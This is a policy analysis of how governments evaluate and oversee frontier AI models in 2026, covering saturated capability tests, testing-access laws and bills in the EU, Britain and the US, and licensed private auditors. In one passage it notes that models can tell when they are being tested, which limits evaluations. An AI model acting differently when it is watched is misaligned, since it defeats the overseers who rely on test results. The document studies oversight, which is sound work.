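Renewing tests works only if the designers aim far enough ahead. At UK AISI's February rate, capability roughly doubled in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A test aimed at the models available at the start would have been out of date by the end, and the institute's more ambitious target was still too low. Building ranges from reusable parts would take less time. Evaluators can also use contests that have no maximum score. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR used a constrained version of a competition in which entrants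 train a small language model as quickly as possible. A more capable entrant can always improve on the record.

Including several levels of difficulty also helps tests keep up with models. The private evaluator Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on easy challenges of 63% for GPT-6 Astra and 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge, so the test can still measure gains at the top level. But designers cannot always predict what models will find difficult. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and only 30% of the medium ones.

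### Deciding without an exact measurement

Governors often don't need to know exactly how capable a model is. If a model breaks into a hardened network in every run, a governor can require stronger safeguards without knowing how much harder a network it could break into. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, before UK AISI had solved the measurement problem. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Astra's early test results were strong enough that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level. UK AISI's results in December supported OpenAI's later judgement that both Astra models reach it.

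Solving Zero Energy sets a lower bound on a model's capability, which can justify restricting the model but not releasing it. To conclude that a model is not dangerous, a governor needs a test that the model fails despite serious attempts to bring out its ability, and saturated tests cannot provide this evidence. The shortage of hard tests is therefore mainly a problem for governors who want to approve models. Without such tests, a cautious governor would restrict more models than necessary, and a permissive one would approve some without good evidence.

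Governments can require a company to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it. METR did something similar on a small scale with GPT-5. It gave OpenAI a checklist of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. Such a requirement would also give developers a reason to pay for harder tests.

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe would not remove the scientific problem, because their tests would have the same limits and models could tell just as easily that they were being tested. If no convincing test exists, a strict requirement becomes a ban, which might be justified for help with biological weapons but would be excessive for most other risks. Regulators should place the full burden of proof on developers only for severe and irreversible harms, and they should say in advance what evidence they would accept.

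## Access, legal powers and independence

The US testing centre apparently had little influence on the restriction of Anthropic's models in June 2026, although it had tested one of them. Lack of skill probably does not explain this, since Transformer counts the centre's small staff among the best technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Research can guide policy only if researchers have access to the models, can publish their findings or pass them on, and can rely on someone in authority to act on those findings.

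### Access under the AI Act

The European Union has the strongest legal right to information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information needed to check whether it obeys the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A developer that ignores a request or obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

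The Commission has so far used these powers mainly where informal contact had failed. In August, it sent its copyright questions to 30 or more companies, none of which had published the required summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks on compliance.

These rights did not get the EU early access to Mythos. It took the EU months to test the model after the US export controls, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that the same thing could happen again. The controls lasted only 18 days, so they cannot explain the whole delay. The Commission also could not enforce the Act until 2 August, and until then it depended on Anthropic's consent.

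The Act applies only to companies that put a model on the European market, so the Office probably has no right to examine a model that a developer offers only to vetted American organisations, even though someone could use that model to attack European networks. If the US government forbids a developer to share a model with foreigners and the Office demands access, the developer cannot obey both.

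### Voluntary testing in Britain

UK AISI has no right to see any model, and in September 2026 it lost early access at least once. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the institute test the model before then, although it had given access to similar American organisations. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute.

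The report is very probably correct. A British government source told the Financial Times that the institute had definitely not tested the model, according to a summary in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson did not deny the report when IT Pro asked, and replied that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic's reason is less clear. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to hold the model back, but nobody has confirmed this, and Anthropic declined to comment.

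Better evidence of American pressure emerged three weeks later. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. This makes the suspicion about Mythos 5.1 more plausible but doesn't prove it. British access continued, and the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But a foreign government can apparently delay tests that both the developer and the institute want.

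Voluntary access has still produced much of what the public knows about frontier models. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, some people dismissed its warnings as marketing. Shah (2026) points out in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI's published tests gave the debate an independent measure of the model's capabilities. Companies may also share more with a partner than with an inspector who can fine them. OpenAI, for example, gave British testers non-public tools that no law required it to share. A legal right to test is therefore most useful when cooperation breaks down.

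### The US executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives the US government early access to some models if their developers agree. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

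The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered only three days would still fit the framework. Since the tests concern cyber capabilities, the framework might not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft had asked for up to 90 days, and industry representatives objected that this would slow product releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*). The cut is somewhat smaller than it looks because the draft counted back from public release, while the final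 order counts back from release to trusted partners, which may come weeks earlier.

Thirty days should be enough to run existing tests; METR had only ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. But thirty days is far too short to design a new test for an unexpected ability, given that UK AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the order could leave gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if the criteria for covered models are too narrow. The order also relies on existing funds. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, and the research service says Congress may want to consider how this affects companies' willingness to cooperate. A developer may now fear that volunteering a model will give officials evidence for a ban.

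The order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with several developers. CAISI's parent institute, NIST, is only one of the bodies that the responsible agencies must consult.

### The American AI Security Act

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wants to make government testing compulsory. He announced the American AI Security Act in September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York. According to MeriTalk's summary of the bill, the Commerce Department would write rules for the models covered. Before releasing such a model, or a substantially modified version, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological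 weapons.

Under a New Jersey congressman's proposal, the NSA would have 30 days to review a powerful AI model before its release and could extend the review once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment, but could release the model if the government didn't finish its review in time.

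| | EU AI Act | British testing | US executive order | American AI Security Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | AI Office or experts it appoints | UK AISI | federal agencies | NSA |
| Must developers cooperate? | yes | no | no | yes |
| Test before release | not a condition of release | if the developer agrees | up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | 30 days, extendable to 60 |
| Power to stop a model | the Commission can restrict it in the EU | none | none in the order | until the developer carries out the recommendations or the deadline passes |

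Release by default turns a shortage of staff into an approval. To see how, take the earlier example, in which testing one model for four serious risks takes 60 person-weeks. If *N* testers each work 44 weeks a year and developers submit *M* models, the number released without a finished review is

*M* − 44*N*/60

as long as the result is positive.

| Testers | Reviews finished in a year | Released by default, 20 submissions | Released by default, 40 submissions |
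|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | about 20 | about 0 | about 20 |
| 18 | about 13 | about 7 | about 27 |
| 9 | about 7 | about 13 | about 33 |

The last column matters because the bill also covers substantial modifications, and developers now improve models repeatedly between major releases. The table is based on submissions arriving evenly over the year, but four models in the same month would need 240 person-weeks of testing. About 56 people could finish that within 30 days, or 28 if the NSA used the extension for every model. The extra month helps with a temporary rush but does little about a permanent shortage, because new models arrive before the team has finished testing the old ones.

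Under this rule, Congress could weaken the review by cutting the NSA's budget, without voting to approve a model. A developer in a hurry would benefit from an understaffed agency and could submit several models at once. The NSA could meet its deadlines by doing shallower reviews, but those would detect fewer dangerous abilities.

The United States has used both defaults in regulating new chemicals. From 1976 a company could start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency took no action within 90 days, which the agency could extend to 180. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on every new chemical before production starts. Many reviews have since run past the deadline, and manufacturers complain about the wait. Under the newer default, a staff shortage delays harmless products, but it also gives companies a reason to support a larger budget for the agency.

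Release by default is defensible if a model stays on the developer's servers and the government can restrict it later. It is a poor rule for models with downloadable weights, which nobody can recall, so Congress should require a finished review before their release. Congress could also start the review period only once the NSA has complete access, so that developers gain nothing by delaying that access.

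Other bills strike a different balance. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their bill uses a compute threshold to decide which developers it covers, so it would have the same loopholes as the European threshold. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a House bill unveiled after the Hugging Face attack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. Without good testing, officials would have to use such a power on little evidence, as they did in June.

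Gottheimer's bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, so he will probably have to reintroduce it.

Even a strong legal power has little effect if officials are afraid to use it. The EU official who spoke to AFP said the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on their technology. Brando Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the AI Office "political backing" and operational independence. The Office is part of the Commission, which also manages Europe's relations with Washington, so the staff who test the models answer to people with other reasons to avoid a dispute.

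### The US centre in 2026

CAISI is more exposed to politics, since Congress has never formally authorised it. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director. The White House removed him after four days, and Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The director of NIST now also runs the centre, which has no permanent head.

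In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, the month before.

The halt drew criticism from the president's own party. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported a role for the NSA but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that the centre's reports help outside researchers and have warned American companies about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

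The June export controls showed how little authority the centre had. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but according to Transformer, it came out of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Nobody in the government or at the companies had a legal duty to consider the centre's results.

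The centre's assessment is not public, so this does not prove that officials ignored a sound warning or overreacted to a minor flaw, and Congress cannot tell whether the restriction followed from the evidence.

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that uses Trump's preferred term for AI. By 30 September, NIST had also retitled its main page on its AI work *Super intelligence* (2017). A few days later the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, it reports to him and Wiles, and the leaders he named come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the War Department and the federal personnel office.

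The change in whom the centre answers to matters more than its new name. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office, according to a story ABC News published in November. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result, but an informal arrangement may leave no record of who asked for a change, which would make such interference hard to detect.

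### The case for closeness and secrecy

Closer ties to the White House could also help the centre, which had little influence in June. Some people told the Associated Press that these ties might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI benefits from its own links to the rest of government. In September 2025, for example, it took on a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. It still publishes detailed results. The American centre's main problem is therefore that it cannot publish and has no protected role, not that it is close to the White House.

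There are also good reasons to keep some findings secret. Publishing exactly how to bypass a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed the weakness, as would publishing details of unrepaired flaws in critical infrastructure. Classified tests have a scientific advantage too, because their questions are less likely to leak into training data.

These reasons justify withholding methods and test questions, but they rarely justify withholding the fact that a test took place or its general result. UK AISI published its success rates on Zero Energy and described the simulation's weaknesses without giving readers a guide to the attack. The American centre could do the same and release further details once developers have fixed the flaws. If even the general result is too sensitive to publish, the centre could send it to the relevant committees of Congress, so that someone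 outside the administration can compare it with the decision.

Testers also need independence from developers. A body that relies on voluntary access may soften its criticism to keep that access. METR acknowledged this pressure after investigating the Hugging Face attack. A legal right of access to the models would reduce this risk, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the next test.

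### Proposals for a statutory footing

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended giving UK AISI a basis in law and a stronger role, alongside a separate independent body to oversee AI. OpenAI also wants the institute at the centre of any new British regime, according to a Mondaq review of that month's events. The government has hinted at an AI bill for some time, but by mid-September it had not published a consultation. The bill may cover much more than frontier models, which would probably slow it down.

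The American proposals are more detailed. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's current role into law, give it slightly more money, and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. The House science committee advanced the bill in June. Some members discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies.

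Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a broader proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act, two days after Trump signed his order. It would authorise the centre for three years at ten times its current annual budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also move the centre out of NIST and have it license private auditors. The main obstacle is a provision that would override state laws on frontier models. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI calls the draft the best federal framework so far, but considers it harmful overall with that provision included.

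The two representatives turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). That was after the Hugging Face attack, so Crowell & Moring's June date for the bill probably refers to the earlier draft.

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not automatically protect its work. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred presidents from dismissing the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a powerful regulator, without good cause. Congress might therefore be unable to protect the centre's director in the same way, especially if it gave the centre power over companies. Congress could more safely require the centre to publish a summary of every completed test, and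 require officials who restrict or approve a model to explain in writing how they used the results.

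## Relying on private evaluators and industry bodies

Governments could also leave most of the testing to private companies and supervise those companies instead. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic sketched this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Under their proposal, a government would decide what result it wants, and private regulators would compete to sell AI companies, including Clark's employer, the cheapest way of achieving it. Governance could then advance as fast as a market does.

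Hadfield and Clark want to correct two weaknesses. Public officials struggle to turn broad legal duties into technical requirements before the technology changes, and industry standards bodies, which have the technical skill, end up making choices that belong to voters. For example, one international standards document on bias in AI offers statistical measures of discrimination, but courts treat statistics as only part of the evidence.

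Some governments write the tests themselves. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that requires developers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. Companies know what such a rule requires, but a model can pass and still be vulnerable to attacks that the questions don't cover.

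### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark explain their model with the risk that someone misuses an AI model to make a biological weapon:

1. The government sets the outcome. It might demand high confidence that even the best known attacks on a model would not help terrorists produce certain toxins. It also announces when licensing will begin and when developers will need a contract with a licensed company.
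2. A government expert group examines the companies that apply for a licence. It decides what counts as "high confidence" and which attacks are the best known.
3. Each developer hires one of the licensed companies, which attacks its models and can impose requirements. The developer may switch to another licensed company.
4. The expert group keeps checking the licensed companies' methods and results, and the government can suspend or revoke a licence.

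The private regulators compete on price and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because a regulator that misses the outcome set by the government loses its licence. This works best where the government can measure the outcome directly. For self-driving cars, it could compare the accident rates of each regulator's clients and close the worst one.

Biological attacks are too rare for such a comparison, so the expert group would have to judge the tests directly. That would take much of the research capacity that the market was supposed to replace.

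The argument that private bodies can move faster is stronger. Private regulators can pay market salaries and attract investment, and they could hold licences in several countries, so each government wouldn't need a full testing team. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI agents may let small teams do far more work, and that competition between new organisations would help society learn how to govern with them. But UK AISI built Zero Energy with a private partner, and METR runs its own tests on the institute's software, so Hadfield and Clark go too far when they say the public sector is unlikely to build the necessary technology.

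### California's auditors

In September 2026 California became the first American state to regulate who may audit AI systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of its two new laws, said the state could not let industry "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

California's AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state if they check whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not do this work, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign an audit to anyone who was responsible for the matter being audited at that company in the previous 12 months.

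The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs), which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses if the fee is at market rates and does not depend on the result. The state can end an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity.

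Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The clause mentions whether an audit took place but not what it found, so a developer might benefit from commissioning one and ignoring it, unless judges look further.

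An earlier version of SB 813 was closer to a regulatory market. According to the California State Assembly, it would have set up a commission to publish minimum standards and more demanding safety standards. The signed law has no such commission and sets no safety outcome. California has therefore created licensed auditors without the public target and the duty to buy their services that would create demand for them. In a narrower field, a separate state law does require operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

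Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the two auditing laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because a separate Californian system could conflict with developing national and international standards. This is a fair concern for companies that operate in many jurisdictions, though SB 813 requires the state to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable. Illinois goes further than California and will require annual audits from 2028.

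### A compulsory federal market

The federal proposals come much closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. Under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an IVO licensed by the federal testing centre, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license IVOs, and it greatly narrows the market for them. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an IVO. Smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety framework, while an IVO would also have to judge whether the framework was good enough.

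To address the pacing problem, the bill requires each applicant to explain how its methods will keep up with new models, and requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of an IVO whose methods become obsolete. IVOs must report at least every six months, a period in which METR's time horizon has recently grown almost threefold. They must also send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new capabilities have invalidated an earlier finding.

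The market would be slow to start, however. The department would have up to 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one got its licence. The first contracts could therefore come more than 18 months after the law passed. At a four-month doubling time, the time horizon would grow about 23-fold in 18 months.

The required outcome is also vague. The bill requires "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. An IVO would have to decide how much risk of mass death a useful model may carry. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make this kind of choice. Congress or the Commerce Department should set a maximum risk for each type of catastrophe and leave IVOs to check whether a model stays below it.

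### Industry bodies and voluntary promises

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. FINRA funds itself with fees from its members, writes rules for them, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join, so it cannot choose a more lenient regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

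FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and few could put much pressure on it on their own. A similar body for AI would depend on a handful of developers for its budget and probably for much of its expertise. It would need a public supervisor comparable to the SEC, which has thousands of staff. Without one, the largest developers could write the rules for themselves and their smaller competitors.

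Other arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. In September 2026, as part of a wider plan for pacing the frontier, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can see problems that a short test before release would miss, such as the early warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. But a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has long stationed inspectors at power plants, employs them itself and limits how long they stay at one site so that they don't become too close to the operator.

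California may put the promise of embedding into practice. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered a state agency to advise him by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier developers, Mondaq reports.

The White House accord of 29 September is weaker because nobody can enforce it in court. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on internal controls, board committees and outside auditors. The Mondaq article on California's legislative session describes the Washington meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight.

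| Form | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor | What the auditor may see | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 (law) | the audited company may pay | the company; the state can end the designation | what the company agrees to show | no duty under this law to fix the problem |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | the developer | the developer; the government can revoke the licence | unredacted records, staff and systems | written response within 14 days, published summary, emergency order if the danger is imminent |
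| Body modelled on FINRA | all members, through fees | no single member | what the body demands from members | fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Embedded evaluators and the accord | as the company arranges | the company | what the company allows | no penalty in the pledges or the accord |

The row on FINRA describes how it treats brokers. The FRONTIER Act is weakest between a recommendation and an emergency order. A developer that hides records or fails to respond faces penalties of up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no clear penalty for one that responds on time and refuses to fix a serious flaw that is not an imminent danger. The Commerce Department decides when corrective action becomes compulsory.

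### When the client can leave

An auditor that depends on its client for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an IVO has *n* clients of equal value and discovers a serious flaw in one client's model. If it reports the flaw, the client leaves with probability *p*. If it keeps quiet, the government finds out with probability *q* and revokes its licence, which costs it all *n* clients. On financial grounds alone, honesty pays if

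*q* > *p*/*n*

Suppose also that six developers each need an IVO, three IVOs split them evenly, and half of all bad reports lead the client to leave. Each IVO then has two clients, so the government must detect at least a quarter of the concealed flaws. With six IVOs and one client each, it must detect at least half. Adding competitors therefore makes each IVO more dependent on its remaining clients, at least in a market with so few buyers.

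Professional pride and concern for safety would keep many evaluators honest even when honesty cost them money. Still, the calculation shows a conflict in the regulatory-markets model. Hadfield and Clark want several licensed regulators in each field, perhaps with a cap on market share, and they want clients to be able to switch easily. This keeps prices down and lets the government revoke a licence without leaving developers unregulated. But it also makes it easier for developers to punish an honest regulator by switching to another.

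The FRONTIER Act reduces this pressure by requiring an IVO to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first. METR, by contrast, let OpenAI redact its report on the Hugging Face attack before publication. But the bill's provisions on IVOs do not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Congress could require government approval for any dismissal, or have the government assign the IVOs and collect their fees. Either change would bring *p* close to zero.

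### The precedent of credit ratings

Credit rating shows what can happen when those being evaluated choose their evaluator. Rating agencies are private companies that estimate how likely a bond's issuer is to repay it. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging issuers. Around the same time, the SEC began officially recognising certain agencies, and financial regulations came to rely on their ratings. Many issuers effectively had to buy a rating but could choose which agency to buy it from.

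Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks packaged thousands of home loans into complex securities. A bank could ask several rating agencies for a preliminary opinion and hire the one that gave the most favourable. According to the official US inquiry into the crisis, Moody's gave its highest rating to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83% of the securities it had given that rating that year. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that corporate bond ratings became less reliable as competition increased. As a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two established agencies gave more generous ratings, and their ratings predicted defaults less well.

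The government also had little ability to judge the rating agencies' work. Congress gave the SEC formal oversight in 2006 but barred it from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. Officials could therefore check an agency's paperwork but could not reject a bad model of the housing market.

Congress fixed part of this in 2010. It created an office in the SEC that examines every recognised agency each year, made the agencies disclose more about their methods and past accuracy, and told regulators to stop relying on ratings in their rules. The Senate had also voted for a public board to assign agencies to complex securities, which would have stopped issuers from shopping for favourable ratings. The final law replaced that measure with a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

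The 2010 reform also exposed the agencies to more lawsuits, and they responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings in official documents. This threatened to shut down part of the bond market, so the SEC waived the requirement to include the ratings. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act protects an IVO from any lawsuit over a catastrophe unless the victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because few evaluators would enter the market if they had to pay for a catastrophe. But an IVO that is merely careless would have little to fear except losing its licence, so the government must be able to recognise careless work.

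### Too few evaluators, and no clearances

Private regulators would recruit from the same small group of researchers as governments do. If each of six developers needed a permanent team of five for each of four severe risks, the IVOs would employ 120 specialists. That is a large share of the few hundred people who may now work on safety at the leading companies.

Strict independence requirements worsen the shortage of evaluators, since many of the best gained their experience at a developer. Beth Barnes, for example, worked at OpenAI before founding METR. The FRONTIER Act requires each IVO to show its independence from the AI industry, so officials would have to decide whether METR's free computing credits disqualify it. They should probably make METR pay for its computing rather than exclude one of the few organisations with the necessary experience.

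Under the bill, a shortage of IVOs could also delay developers' duty to hire one, because the one-year period starts only once a licensed IVO has free capacity. If no IVO qualifies, the duty never takes effect. The bill also provides for annual reports by Congress's audit office on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, which would at least reveal such a shortage.

Some tests require classified information, and private evaluators generally cannot get a security clearance on their own. A federal agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor them, and the process can take months. An IVO without cleared staff could not use the government's classified cyber tests or properly check whether a model reveals secrets about nuclear weapons. The FRONTIER Act's licensing provisions do not mention clearances. The simplest option would be to leave these tests to government laboratories and have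 the IVO include a summary in its report.

### How much capacity the government must keep

Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need enough technical expertise to judge private regulators and make the threat of losing a licence realistic. They don't put a number on it, but the inequality above gives a rough idea. The chance of catching a concealed flaw is the share of assessments the government repeats, *r*, multiplied by the chance that its own test finds the flaw, *s*. The government must therefore repeat at least

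*r* = *p*/(*ns*)

of the assessments. With *p* at one half, two clients per IVO and a government test that finds half of all flaws, it would have to repeat 50% of them. In the earlier example, testing 20 models a year for four risks took about 27 full-time testers, so repeating half of that work would take about 14. Better tests or a rule against dismissing IVOs would reduce the number further.

Private evaluators would save a government work on routine testing. It would still need people who can set the outcomes, examine an applicant's methods and design a test the private evaluators have not thought of. Those people are the hardest to hire, and 14 average testers could not replace them.

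Aviation shows the danger of a regulator keeping too few staff of its own. Boeing employees certified much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 1,500 of them worked in this delegation programme, while the FAA office that supervised Boeing had just over 40 staff. The FAA did not fully understand new software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it. It also barred the agency from delegating decisions about critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

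A similar rule would suit frontier AI. IVOs could do the routine assessments, while the government checked the threat model and the main test for each severe harm before relying on the IVOs' results. The government would also need enough spare testers to take over the clients of an IVO that lost its licence. Otherwise, revoking the licence would leave those developers unchecked, so officials would hesitate to do it.

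## Speeding up governance with AI, or slowing AI development

People who govern AI but are short of staff and time can still narrow the gap between governance and AI capabilities by using AI to do their own work faster or by getting developers to slow down. Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, calls slowing down "capability restraint". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* lists it as one of three "security factors", along with safety progress and risk evaluation, both of which AI tools might speed up.

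### Which work AI could shorten

AI already does some of this work. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of its analysis of the Hugging Face attack. Coding agents could repair the broken test tasks that slow down METR's evaluations. Officials could have a model sort thousands of replies to a consultation, compare a draft rule with existing law, or check every safety report for missing sections. Designing new tests is harder for AI, and in November METR's staff found none of the models' attempts useful.

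No model can consent to a law on behalf of voters or accept a compromise for a government. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence and answer it, and a judge must hear both sides. AI could also prolong bargaining over a law if it makes amendments easier to draft and legislators propose many more of them.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times faster, a procedure that took *T* months now takes

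*T*(1 − *a* + *a*/*k*)

AI helps most where the legislature has already granted the power to act. Suppose a rule takes 12 months, a third of which is technical work that AI speeds up tenfold. The rule would still take 8.4 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below eight. But if an agency already has the power to decide on each model, and technical work fills 80% of the month it needs, the same tools would cut that month to about eight or nine days.

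Developers use the same tools. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its models, which speeds up its work. If this speedup shortened the doubling time from 4 months to 2.8, it would cancel the governor's entire gain on the 12-month rule.

### Rules that wait for automated compliance

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier predict that future AI systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply and without supervision. Legislators now have to choose between regulating too early, which may stifle useful products, and regulating too late. Cheaper compliance would lower the cost of regulating early.

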